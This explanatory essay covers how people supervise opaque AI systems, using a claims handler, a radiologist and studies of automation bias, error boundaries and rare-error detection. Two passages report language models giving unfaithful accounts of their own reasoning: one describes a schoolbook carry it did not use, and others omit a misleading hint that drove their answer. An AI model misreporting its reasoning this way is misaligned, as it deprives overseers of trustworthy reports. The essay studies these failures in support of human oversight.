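# The skills people need to supervise AI systems whose reasoning is hard to explain

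## What does it mean to supervise an AI system whose reasoning is hidden?

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring the system in use and intervening when it goes wrong. Many of the people who do this work have another job title, such as claims handler at an insurance company. When a claim for a damaged car arrives, the handler's screen shows a model's estimate of the chance that the claim is fraudulent, say 0.83. The handler can pay the claim, ask the customer for more papers or pass the file to the investigators. The employer expects the handler to treat the number as advice, overrule it when it looks wrong, and defend the outcome if the customer complains. The handler can call the garage and study the photographs, but can't tell from the screen whether the 0.83 came from an odd repair bill or from the customer's postcode.

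### Why the reasoning is hidden

A system is opaque when its users cannot trace how it got from input to output. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), separated three sources of opacity that are often confused. The first is secrecy, since the insurer or its software vendor may keep the workings private to protect a product or to stop fraudsters from gaming it. The second is lack of technical training, since most claims handlers cannot read code or statistics. The third is the scale and character of learned models, which even an expert with full access may be unable to understand. The 0.83 came from a training process that adjusted a very large number of internal values until the outputs fitted past cases, not from a rule that someone wrote, and those values need not match any reason a person would give. Burrell's own examples, a network that reads handwritten digits and a spam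 filter, were tiny by current standards but already showed this mismatch.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A contract or a court can end secrecy, and a course can supply training, but neither removes the difficulty caused by the model's size.

This problem was less severe in older systems. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that advised on infections, used rules that people had written and had a component for explaining its decisions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a rule-based system can show the exact rule it ran, whereas a modern language model computes in a highly nonlinear way and has no such rule to show.

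A language model can, however, give a fluent explanation of how it reached an answer that doesn't describe the computation it used. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models, as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide. Tracing captured only a fraction of the computation, and it took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of some tens of words, far longer than the minutes a claims handler has.

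An explanation of an AI system's output is *plausible* when it convinces people or resembles human reasoning, and *faithful* when it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves are often highly plausible but of doubtful faithfulness, partly because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without separate access to what happened inside it.

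The reasons a model states often leave out what influenced its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly downloadable models that write out working before they answer. It gave them exam questions with a misleading hint attached, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 responses, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. The answer shown to the user mentioned the hint in about a third of these responses. In another 55% the hint appeared only in the working, and in 12% it appeared in neither. Young counted keywords, which can miss paraphrases and include unrelated uses of words like "source" or "pattern". Results also varied widely between models, with the share of responses that mentioned the hint only in the working ranging from 20% to 95%. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but the gap between the working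 and the answer is too large for the counting method to explain. The newest commercial models also show users only a summary of the working.

There is also evidence that a model's explanations of its own answers can be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and compared it with explanations by outside models that had seen only the inputs and outputs. The model's own explanations helped more with prediction in every model family, even when the outside model was stronger. Other tests of self-knowledge have had weaker results. For example, models predict their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predict that of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed overall, which seems right. On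 average, a self-explanation is some evidence about how a model will behave, but the handler, who has one claim and one paragraph of explanation, cannot tell from that paragraph whether it is faithful.

### The demand for explicability

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared six prominent sets of ethical principles for AI, with 47 principles in all. Four principles from medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) covered much of their content. Floridi and Cowls added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). A system should be intelligible to customers and patients as well as to engineers. They argue that accountability depends on intelligibility, because finding the right person to hold to account after a serious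 harm requires some understanding of why the harm arose.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI made explicability one of the four principles in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, also published in 2019. The guidelines put more weight on openness. Organisations should say what a system is for and what it can do, and should explain decisions, as far as possible, to the people affected, who otherwise cannot properly contest them. The group made accountability a separate requirement. It also acknowledged that some models are black boxes, and asked for alternatives in those cases, such as audits and records that let someone trace a decision afterwards.

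Explicability requires that an AI system's output be intelligible and that someone be accountable for it. In the claims office, the insurer can name a responsible person in an afternoon, usually the claims handler, but nobody can make the system's score intelligible that quickly. The handler therefore has to answer for a score they cannot explain.

The handler can still do sense-making, which means fitting cues into an account of what is going on and revising that account when cues do not fit. Here the cues are the score, the papers in the file and the model's record on similar claims. The data/frame theory, a psychological model of sense-making, calls the account a frame.

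### Supervisory control and its ironies

Engineers faced this situation long before machine learning. They call it supervisory control, in which a computer continuously runs a process through its own sensors and actuators while a person sets its goals, watches, and occasionally steps in. Thomas Sheridan of MIT developed the idea from the 1960s on, at first for remotely operated manipulators, and later it was also applied to cockpits and power stations.

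*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what goes wrong when people supervise automated systems. Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks people are unreliable and so automates everything that can be specified. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These form an "arbitrary collection of tasks", which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

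Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions. An operator who has spent months watching may overshoot, making the process swing around its target, and then be unable to tell whether a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction caused the readings. People also take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

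Knowledge also fades without use. People more easily retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that people would retain much classroom theory without practice. In 1983, the people monitoring automated plants were former manual operators, so the plants relied on skills that the next generation would have no chance to acquire. An insurer today may be in a similar position if its older handlers spent years investigating claims by hand and its new ones have never seen a claim without a score, though how much skill people lose this way needs to be measured.

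Supervisors also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has not had that time, and must act on very little information or wait.

The supervisor's remaining task is to watch the system, which is hard to do for long. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

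The company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and now asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator can't redo them in real time, and can only judge at some higher level whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make a decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve it. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task". Her final irony is that the most reliable systems, which need human help least often, may need the most spending on operator training, because the work itself no longer provides any.

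*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's studies, mostly of process plants and aircraft, and not all of it applies to a claims office. Claims handlers don't control a process that can oscillate, and they seldom have to act within seconds. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. In other respects, a learned model is harder to supervise. Bainbridge's computers followed rules that someone had specified, so there was a fact about whether they were following them correctly. The fraud score has no such specification. Bainbridge advised that, where a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient, and that automatic systems should fail obviously. A learned model meets neither condition, since its method is hard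 to follow and a wrong score of 0.83 looks the same as a right one.

### Relying on the system too much or too little

Human-factors researchers call the condition of the operator in Bainbridge's control room the out-of-the-loop problem. People who have only been watching an automated process notice its faults late and take over slowly or badly, because they lack an up-to-date understanding of it and the practice needed to step in. A handler who has approved two hundred low-scoring files in a row has no real understanding of any of them.

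Automation bias is different from being out of the loop, though the two often occur together. Herrewijnen and colleagues define it as users' tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. A fuller definition is the tendency to act on automated advice, or on the absence of a warning, when other evidence should have prevailed. A handler shows this bias by referring a customer to the investigators because of a high score, even though every invoice in the file checks out. A handler also shows it by paying a claim with a plainly altered invoice because the score was low and no flag appeared. Both handlers had the evidence but gave it too little weight, whereas an operator who is out of the loop never had it.

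The aim is appropriate reliance rather than general distrust. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An invented example shows why this is harder than it sounds. Suppose the model sorts 100 claims into "pay" and "refer" and gets 90 right. A handler who accepts everything also gets 90 right, so adds nothing. A second handler overrules the model nine times, correcting six of its ten errors and spoiling three correct results, and ends with 93. A third overrules it on nine claims picked at random. The model will have been right on about eight of those, so the third handler ends with about 83, well below the model's 90.

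The second and third handlers override the system equally often, so an employer cannot tell which of them is good at the job by counting overrides, whether it treats them as a sign of diligence or of obstinacy. The handlers may not know either, because a fraudulent claim may never be discovered once it is paid.

### Operators, supervisors and designers

Three roles recur in this kind of work. An operator works with the system case by case or minute by minute. A supervisor is responsible for noticing when the system is wrong and stopping or correcting it. A designer builds or configures the system, the work around it, or its interface, which is everything through which people see what the system does and act on it. A manager who decides that scores above 0.8 go straight to the investigators counts as a designer. The table shows these roles in the claims office.

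| Role | Can see | Can change | May take the blame for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (claims handler) | One file and its score | The outcome of that claim | A bad decision on that file |
| Supervisor (team leader or quality reviewer) | Many files, with overrides and complaints | Individual outcomes, and whether the team goes on using the score | Errors that went on unnoticed or uncorrected |
| Designer (vendor's engineer, or the manager who sets the threshold) | Training data and test results, but rarely the reason for a single score | The model, the threshold, the screen and the time allowed per claim | Faults in the model, and a set-up in which people cannot catch them |

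One person can hold two of these roles, like the handler, who is an operator and also supervises the score on each file. The roles can also belong to different people. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, give the example of a mental-health chatbot that a patient uses while someone else watches the conversations for signs of danger. The overseer does not need to be an expert in the subject. In a hospital, one person might track the system's overall technical performance while doctors judge the individual outputs.

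Ditz and colleagues also list four conditions for effective oversight, which they credit to earlier work by Sterz and others. Overseers need *epistemic access*, meaning enough knowledge of the system and of the effects of their own interventions. They need *causal power*, the ability to change the result. They also need *self-control*, which fatigue or threats can take away, and *fitting intentions*, which a malicious overseer lacks and which poor working conditions can weaken in an honest one. The claims handler has causal power over each file but very little epistemic access to the score.

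The designer controls most of these conditions, including whether the screen shows the model's past error rate and whether overruling a score takes one click or a written justification to a manager. Bainbridge counted designers' errors as a major source of operating problems, and added that people who had collected data on these errors were reluctant to publish it because the figures are hard to interpret. The handler's errors are much easier to find, since each one is recorded in a file under the handler's name.

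## What does a supervisor need to know about the system?

A claims handler who can't follow the fraud model's reasoning still knows things that help in judging a score of 0.83, such as what an honest repair bill looks like and which claims the model has got wrong before. Whether this knowledge can make up for not seeing the reasoning depends on how people make judgements without it. Research on sense-making, much of it older than current AI, describes this in some detail.

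### Cues and frames

*Sensemaking Revisited* summarises the organisational psychologist Karl Weick's 1995 account of how people make sense of surprising events at work. In this account, people give a cue meaning by placing it in a frame, category or story they have already learnt. For example, an invoice dated on a public holiday means little to a new handler but could suggest forgery to one who has seen forged invoices.

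*Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) applies Weick's seven properties of sense-making to people who use machine-learning systems. People favour the interpretation that supports their idea of who they are, and they shape it for the audience that will judge them. They make sense of things in retrospect, amid interruptions, and from the few cues that stand out. Their actions also create part of what they later observe. When police patrol the "hot spots" that a program predicts, they make arrests there, and the arrests seem to confirm the prediction. Similarly, if claims handlers refer only high-scoring claims to investigators, the investigators will find fraud only among those claims, and the model will seem accurate to the handlers however much fraud the low-scoring claims contain.

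Weick's seventh property is that people settle for plausibility over accuracy. They stop looking once they have an account that is good enough to act on. Weick thought this mostly sensible, since nobody can take in all the available information. But it is a hazard for someone checking an AI system, because a fluent explanation from the system gives them a plausible account without any effort. Kaur and colleagues therefore expect people to understand a case less well if they see the system's explanation before thinking about the case themselves. They argue from theory and illustrative scenarios, so this is still a hypothesis.

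*Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006) describes the process in more detail with its data/frame theory. People always begin with a frame, such as a story or a diagnosis, even if it is minimal. One or two cues suggest the frame, which then guides what they look for and what they count as relevant. When something doesn't fit, they may question the frame, and then keep it, compare it with a rival or replace it.

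### One X-ray, step by step

Kaur and colleagues imagine a radiologist who reads chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 with the help of a classifier, a model that sorts images into positive and negative. The software also shows a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output. The classifier in their example has a fault that DeGrave and colleagues found in a real one in 2021. The real model sometimes relied on laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that show left and right. These varied with how the X-ray was taken, which happened to correlate with whether the patient had the disease.

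The radiologist first sees the word "positive" and some colour over the lungs. These cues suggest a frame, which is that the classifier has found an infection. The frame leads the radiologist to examine the coloured part of the lungs. The radiologist might find a faint haze there and count it as support for the frame, even though the same haze might have seemed unremarkable on another day.

The map has also coloured the edges of the image, by the shoulders and diaphragm, where the radiologist would not look for the infection. In the scenario, the radiologist wonders whether the patient coughed and moved during the exposure, which would account for the odd edges. Having explained the anomaly away, the radiologist keeps the frame and continues the reading.

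The coughing story is plausible, since patients do move, but it is a mistake to accept it without checking. Movement blurs the ribs and the diaphragm, so a sharp image would be strong evidence against the story, and checking takes a few seconds. It is reasonable to keep a frame when the explanation that preserves it has passed a check like this. Verification means gathering evidence that could show an output is wrong, which is different from looking the output over.

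If the image is sharp, the radiologist needs another frame, perhaps that the classifier is responding to how the picture was taken rather than to the lungs. Different data then matter, such as where the marker sits, which machine produced the image, and whether the output changes when someone crops the marker out. If cropping changes the output to "negative", the radiologist should replace the old frame but not conclude that the patient is healthy. The output is no longer evidence either way, so the radiologist has to judge the haze without it.

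The radiologist could reach the second frame only by knowing that image classifiers pick up shortcuts of this kind. Medical training does not necessarily teach that, and the map shows where the classifier was sensitive but not why. When supervisors cannot inspect a system's chain of reasoning, they must rely largely on ideas about how the system might be going wrong and some means of testing them.

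Kaur and colleagues take their remedies from organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Staff there look for small failures, distrust simple explanations and defer to whoever knows the details. A doctor's screen could show a prompt to look at patients with similar symptoms and a different diagnosis, or a list of the factors that counted least. Members of a care team could each judge the case alone before they discuss it. These steps take time, so a busy department would probably have to limit them to some cases.

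### Knowing where the system fails

It helps supervisors to know in advance which outputs deserve their time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *error boundary* for the line between the inputs a system gets right and the inputs it gets wrong. Formally, it is a function, *f*, that returns "true" for an input when the system's output is correct and "false" when it isn't. The supervisor has a mental model, a working idea of where the system is reliable and how it fails. In its simplest form, this model is also a function, *m*, which maps the features the supervisor can see to "trust" or "don't trust" and includes nothing about how the system arrives at its outputs. The closer *m* is to *f*, the better the supervisor's decisions.

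Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test how well people learn such boundaries. Objects pass along an assembly line, and an AI adviser labels each one as defective or not. Players earn 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lose 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They can also press a button that always gives the right answer but earns nothing. The researchers generated the true labels so that players could learn when to believe the adviser but not how to judge the objects themselves.

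The payments show why the pattern of errors matters as much as their number. Suppose Marvin mislabels 20 of 100 objects. If the 20 errors are exactly the small circles, a player who learns this can accept the other 80 labels and earn $3.20. If the errors are random, there is no pattern to learn. Accepting a label then earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average, and pressing the button also earns zero, so no strategy makes money in the long run.

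Even a simple error boundary takes time to learn. One player, whose Marvin always failed on small circles, lost money on a small red circle and learned to overrule Marvin on those. The player then lost money on small blue circles, learned to overrule Marvin on those too, and made another mistake on a small red one before learning to distrust Marvin on all small circles, after about 45 rounds. Scores fell when the boundary combined two patterns ("red and square, or small and circle") and generally fell when the objects had more visible features. In the hardest version, where Marvin failed on 85% of the objects inside the pattern and 15% of those outside it, the share of players who chose correctly stayed close to half and showed almost no improvement over time.

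Real supervisors probably do worse than these results suggest. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, and everyone learned immediately whether each decision was right, which a claims handler may never learn. An insurer that wants its handlers to know the error boundary has to collect failures deliberately, for example by investigating a random sample of low-scoring claims. Research on the subject is also limited, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies compared different patterns of AI errors.

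Errors that look random to a supervisor may follow a pattern in data the supervisor can't see. For example, a medical system may have more recent test results than the doctor's screen shows. If the system fails on a particular combination of those results, the doctor won't be able to learn from experience when to expect errors.

People who know when a system fails can sometimes keep it out of those situations. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which researchers made an AI fail in set situations, such as when an enemy stood in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could use their own units to draw the enemy out of that quarter and keep the AI working. The paper suggests that a team may do better with a simpler, more consistent AI than with a more capable but less predictable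 one.

### When an update moves the errors

An error boundary is only worth learning if it doesn't change. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients.

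A more accurate model can do more harm than the one it replaces. Suppose the old model made 50 errors among 1,000 patients, all on younger patients. The doctor reviewed the predictions for younger patients and caught 40 of the errors, so 10 got through. The new model makes only 20 errors, but all 20 get through because they concern elderly patients, whose predictions she accepts without review.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old model's correct outputs that the new model also gets right. In the invented case this is 930 out of 950, or 98%. The score is high even though all 20 new errors are in cases the doctor has stopped checking. For her, a compatible update would add no errors on the patients for whom she trusts the system.

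The effect appeared in the Marvin game too. After 75 of 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some players. Players whose updated Marvin made errors in new places did worse than players whose Marvin had not changed. When the update only removed errors, scores went up.

Bansal and colleagues also retrained models that predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The new versions were more accurate overall but were right on only 40% to 76% of the cases the old versions had got right. The old versions were trained on 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000, so most real updates are probably less disruptive. Penalizing new errors more heavily during training made updates more compatible, at first with little loss of accuracy. A supervisor still needs to know when the model has changed, because their experience of the old one may no longer apply.

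### Guessing from a few answers

Marvin has one job, but a general-purpose language model has thousands of uses, and people have to guess where it will fail from the few answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes this guessing with a "human generalisation function", *b(x | x′, f)*, which is a person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly, given how it answered another question, *x′*.

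In an online survey, respondents estimated a model's chance of getting one question right, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 examples of this, using questions from 79 kinds of test. For most random pairs of questions, respondents kept their original estimate. When they changed it, a small language model could partly predict the revision. Wrong answers changed respondents' minds more often than right ones, and seeing a model fail an easy question tended to lower their expectations for a hard one.

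People judge one another's expertise roughly by generalizing from one answer to others, but this can mislead them about a language model. Llama 2, a model from 2023, correctly worked out a quantity in economics, which made respondents more confident that it would get a basic sum right, but it then failed the sum. A more capable model can mislead users more. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user may rightly use the weaker model only for arithmetic, but trust the stronger one with all mathematics and end up with more wrong answers.

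Vafa and colleagues compared eight models on how well people's predicted beliefs matched the models' actual performance. GPT-4 came first when right and wrong answers counted equally, but last when mistakes counted so heavily that a user would want to be 99% sure. The gap in the second case was small (0.379 against 0.392 for the best model), and the beliefs were estimated by a statistical model of the survey. It is therefore safer to conclude only that GPT-4's greater ability gave no advantage when mistakes counted heavily.

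Current models are far better at arithmetic than Llama 2, but their abilities remain uneven. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) describes a "jagged intelligence" that combines superhuman performance on some tasks with brittle failures on others. It is still unclear whether people have become better at predicting those failures.

### Four kinds of knowledge

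A supervisor who disagrees with a system may be wrong. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the AI model, the user's mental model and the reality they both concern, and argues that there can be a gap between any two of them. The user may misunderstand the system, the system may misrepresent reality, and the user may misunderstand reality. To tell which has happened, a supervisor needs to know the subject matter, the system's limits, the setting in which people use its outputs, and how their own judgment can fail.

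Suppose the claim that scored 0.83 is for water damage to a car in a town that flooded last week. A handler who knows about cars can see that silt under the seats fits a flood, and there is evidence that this kind of expertise predicts who catches AI errors. A handler who knows the system's limits knows that it tends to treat a sudden cluster of similar claims as organised fraud. One who knows the setting knows that a referral takes six weeks and that the customer needs the car for work. The handler may also have exposed a fraudster from that town last month and been looking for another ever since, which a handler who knows their own fallibility will allow for.

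A supervisor needs to know the setting where the system is used, which is easy to overlook because it is separate from the system and the subject. Kaur and colleagues discuss a model that detects diabetic eye disease, which was built with American data and then used in Thailand. Many clinics there had no dedicated room for photographing eyes, so image quality varied. Patients used to waiting weeks for a result might also get a same-day referral to a specialist in a distant city, with no time set aside for the journey. A supervisor who checked only whether the diagnosis was right would have missed the problem with referrals.

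Working with a system can also change a supervisor's own judgement. *Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) argues that AI can change how people think about a problem, and criticises earlier research for treating people as static recipients of advice. A handler who has seen thousands of scores may have come to suspect the same invoices the model flags, in which case their agreement is only weak confirmation that the model is right. A handler who notes their judgement before looking at the score can compare the two, though this doesn't undo the influence of earlier scores.

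Few people have all four kinds of knowledge. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) reports a growing divide between new experts, who know a lot about AI but little about their field, and older experts, who know a lot about their field but little about AI. A team can combine its members' knowledge if they see the same cases and talk about them.

### Mechanism or behaviour?

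Researchers disagree about whether supervisors also need to know how a system works inside. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues hold that subject experts need some technical understanding of a model to use it responsibly. Aviation has long expected this of pilots, and drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it than drivers who only know the buttons. Bansal and colleagues distinguish knowing how a system works from knowing when it errs, and point out that the first may not show a person when to step in. Their players did well against Marvin without knowing how it worked.

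In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a job application letter under time pressure, with an assistant that suggested the next sentence. Some participants watched a video on how to use the assistant, and others watched one that also explained how it worked. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some suggestions. Participants who saw the explanation understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers suspect that understanding the assistant made them overconfident.

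The study is small, and a pilot with eight people had pointed the other way. In the pilot, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew the mechanism contained errors, compared with 22% for the others. The planted mistakes were also unrelated to how language models work. An accurate explanation of the technology would, if anything, lead people to expect good grammar. The experiment is therefore a warning that general technical knowledge can raise confidence without improving checks, but it is weaker evidence about the value of knowing the mechanisms that cause the errors.

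People who don't learn how a system works tend to make assumptions about it anyway. Saßmannshausen and Wagener argue that users carry over mental models from older software and from human teamwork, and that neither describes generative AI accurately. Someone used to calculators expects a system that was right once to be right again, and someone used to working with colleagues expects a system that can solve hard problems to solve easy ones too.

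Knowing how the system behaves is enough as long as new cases resemble those on which someone has recorded its errors. For other cases, a supervisor needs a reason to suspect one kind of failure rather than another, and knowing a little about how the system works can provide one. The radiologist did not need to know the classifier's millions of internal values, but did need to know that it could learn from anything in the image that correlated with the diagnosis, including a letter at the edge.

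## Why do people miss AI errors, and what do those who catch them do?

A radiologist who knows that classifiers pick up shortcuts still has to decide, for each image, whether the output is wrong. The radiologist can make the mistake of accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one. Signal detection theory, the standard account in psychology of how people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes between these two mistakes.

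### Hits and false alarms

The *hit rate*, H, is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer flags. The *false-alarm rate*, FA, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags by mistake. The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression that something is off. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever passes a certain level. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the level at which the reviewer starts flagging. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the usual formulas to people who check AI-assisted work:

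d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of zero. A reviewer with a high c flags only outputs that look badly wrong.

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 outputs, 2% of them wrong. The reviewer has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. The reviewer catches 14 of the 20 errors but also flags 98 of the 980 good outputs, so only one flag in eight is right. If the developer improves the system until only 0.2% of its outputs are wrong, a reviewer with the same hit and false-alarm rates still raises about 100 false alarms, and only about one flag in seventy is right.

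Few people would keep flagging at that rate. If the reviewer flags only 2% of good outputs, with the same d′, the hit rate falls to about 40%.

| Per 1,000 outputs | 2% wrong, reviewer flags 10% of good outputs | 0.2% wrong, same criterion | 0.2% wrong, reviewer flags 2% of good outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Errors caught, on average | 14 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| False alarms | 98 | about 100 | about 20 |
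| Flags that are right | 1 in 8 | about 1 in 70 | about 1 in 26 |

The reluctance can be perfectly sensible. In signal detection theory, the best criterion depends on how rare errors are and on what each mistake costs. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, a reviewer should flag an output only when the evidence is at least this many times likelier to come from a wrong output than from a right one:

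((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The first factor, the ratio of good outputs to wrong ones, is 49 when 2% of outputs are wrong and 499 when 0.2% are. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer who flags 10% of good outputs is about right at the 2% error rate. At 0.2%, the same reviewer should flag only about 0.5% of good outputs, and would then catch little more than a fifth of the errors. Asking the reviewer to take more care would not help much. To catch more of those errors, the employer has to provide better evidence, which raises d′, or accept many more false alarms.

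Error rates of this size occur in practice. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of clinical summaries written by language models, in which 1.47% contained invented material and 3.45% had omissions. It also describes court filings that cited invented cases. In one filing, neither the lawyer who submitted it nor the trial court noticed that the cases did not exist, and the court relied on them in an order that a higher court later vacated.

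An employer who tests reviewers has to count false alarms as well as errors caught, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and scoring whether reviewers leave those statements unflagged.

### Rare targets, tired watchers and complacency

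When targets are rare, people require more evidence before reporting one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that began this line of research. When they reduced the share of displays that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Targets are even rarer in breast cancer screening in North America, where three or four of every 1,000 women screened have the disease, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

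*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers wanted much more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity, or ability to tell a target from a distractor, did not reliably change. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers also look at fewer objects and answer "absent" faster when targets are rare. Radiologists and airport screeners showed about the same shift as novices.

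The true shift may be somewhat smaller than Caruso and colleagues' average. Small studies reported the largest effects, which can happen when journals reject unimpressive results, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

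A claims handler seldom gets such feedback, so the effect may be weaker there than in the laboratory. It could even reverse, because in some sorting tasks without feedback, people widen their idea of what belongs in a category when examples of it become rarer. A handler who almost never sees a bad score might start to object to scores that are only slightly off. Most of this research used letters, luggage and medical images, so the figures may not apply to reading an AI-written paragraph.

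The effect does appear among people who label data for AI systems. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individual labellers missed 51.1% of targets when one item in ten contained a target. Pooling more judgements reduced errors in most conditions but not in this one. A majority vote helps only if each voter is right more often than not, so an employer who adds a second and third reviewer to catch rare errors may gain nothing from having them vote. Treating an item as an error if any reviewer flags it would catch more errors but also produce more false alarms.

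Vigilance also declines the longer someone watches, which is a separate problem from the rarity of errors. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective visual attention refers to this decline. In the classic vigilance experiments, the signal appeared only briefly, but an X-ray or an AI-written letter stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. Fading attention is therefore probably a greater danger for someone who watches a system act in real time than for someone who reviews finished documents.

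Complacency means checking an automated system less than one should because it has been reliable. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted output without much thought. One described checking a system at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake, which is often reasonable. Some knew they were doing it, but others noticed only afterwards. One user started checking again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

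### Planting errors on purpose

Airports counter the rarity of real threats by showing screeners fake ones. Threat image projection, which many countries require by law, inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a screener spots one, the machine immediately shows that it was fake. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. The fake images keep screeners attentive and also measure their attention, by giving the employer a hit rate it could not otherwise know.

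Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 81 people searched arrays of letters for a T or an O, which appeared in 10% of the real trials. Planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%. But detection improved mainly for the letter that the researchers planted more often, rising from 70.5% to 78.9%. The rise for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, was small enough to be chance. Eye tracking in a related experiment suggested that this happened because people had begun to look first at shapes resembling the letter they kept being shown.

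This limits how much planted errors can help an AI supervisor. If an insurer plants only altered invoices, its claims handlers will probably get better at finding altered invoices, but may not notice that a model has started to penalise claims from one postcode. The planted errors have to resemble the real ones and cover their full range, which is difficult when nobody knows the range. Airports have trouble even when the threats are known. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that some of the threat images added to X-rays of bags look unrealistic, which could make them less useful.

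Other results are less encouraging than Becker and colleagues'. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, such as slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only short periods of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

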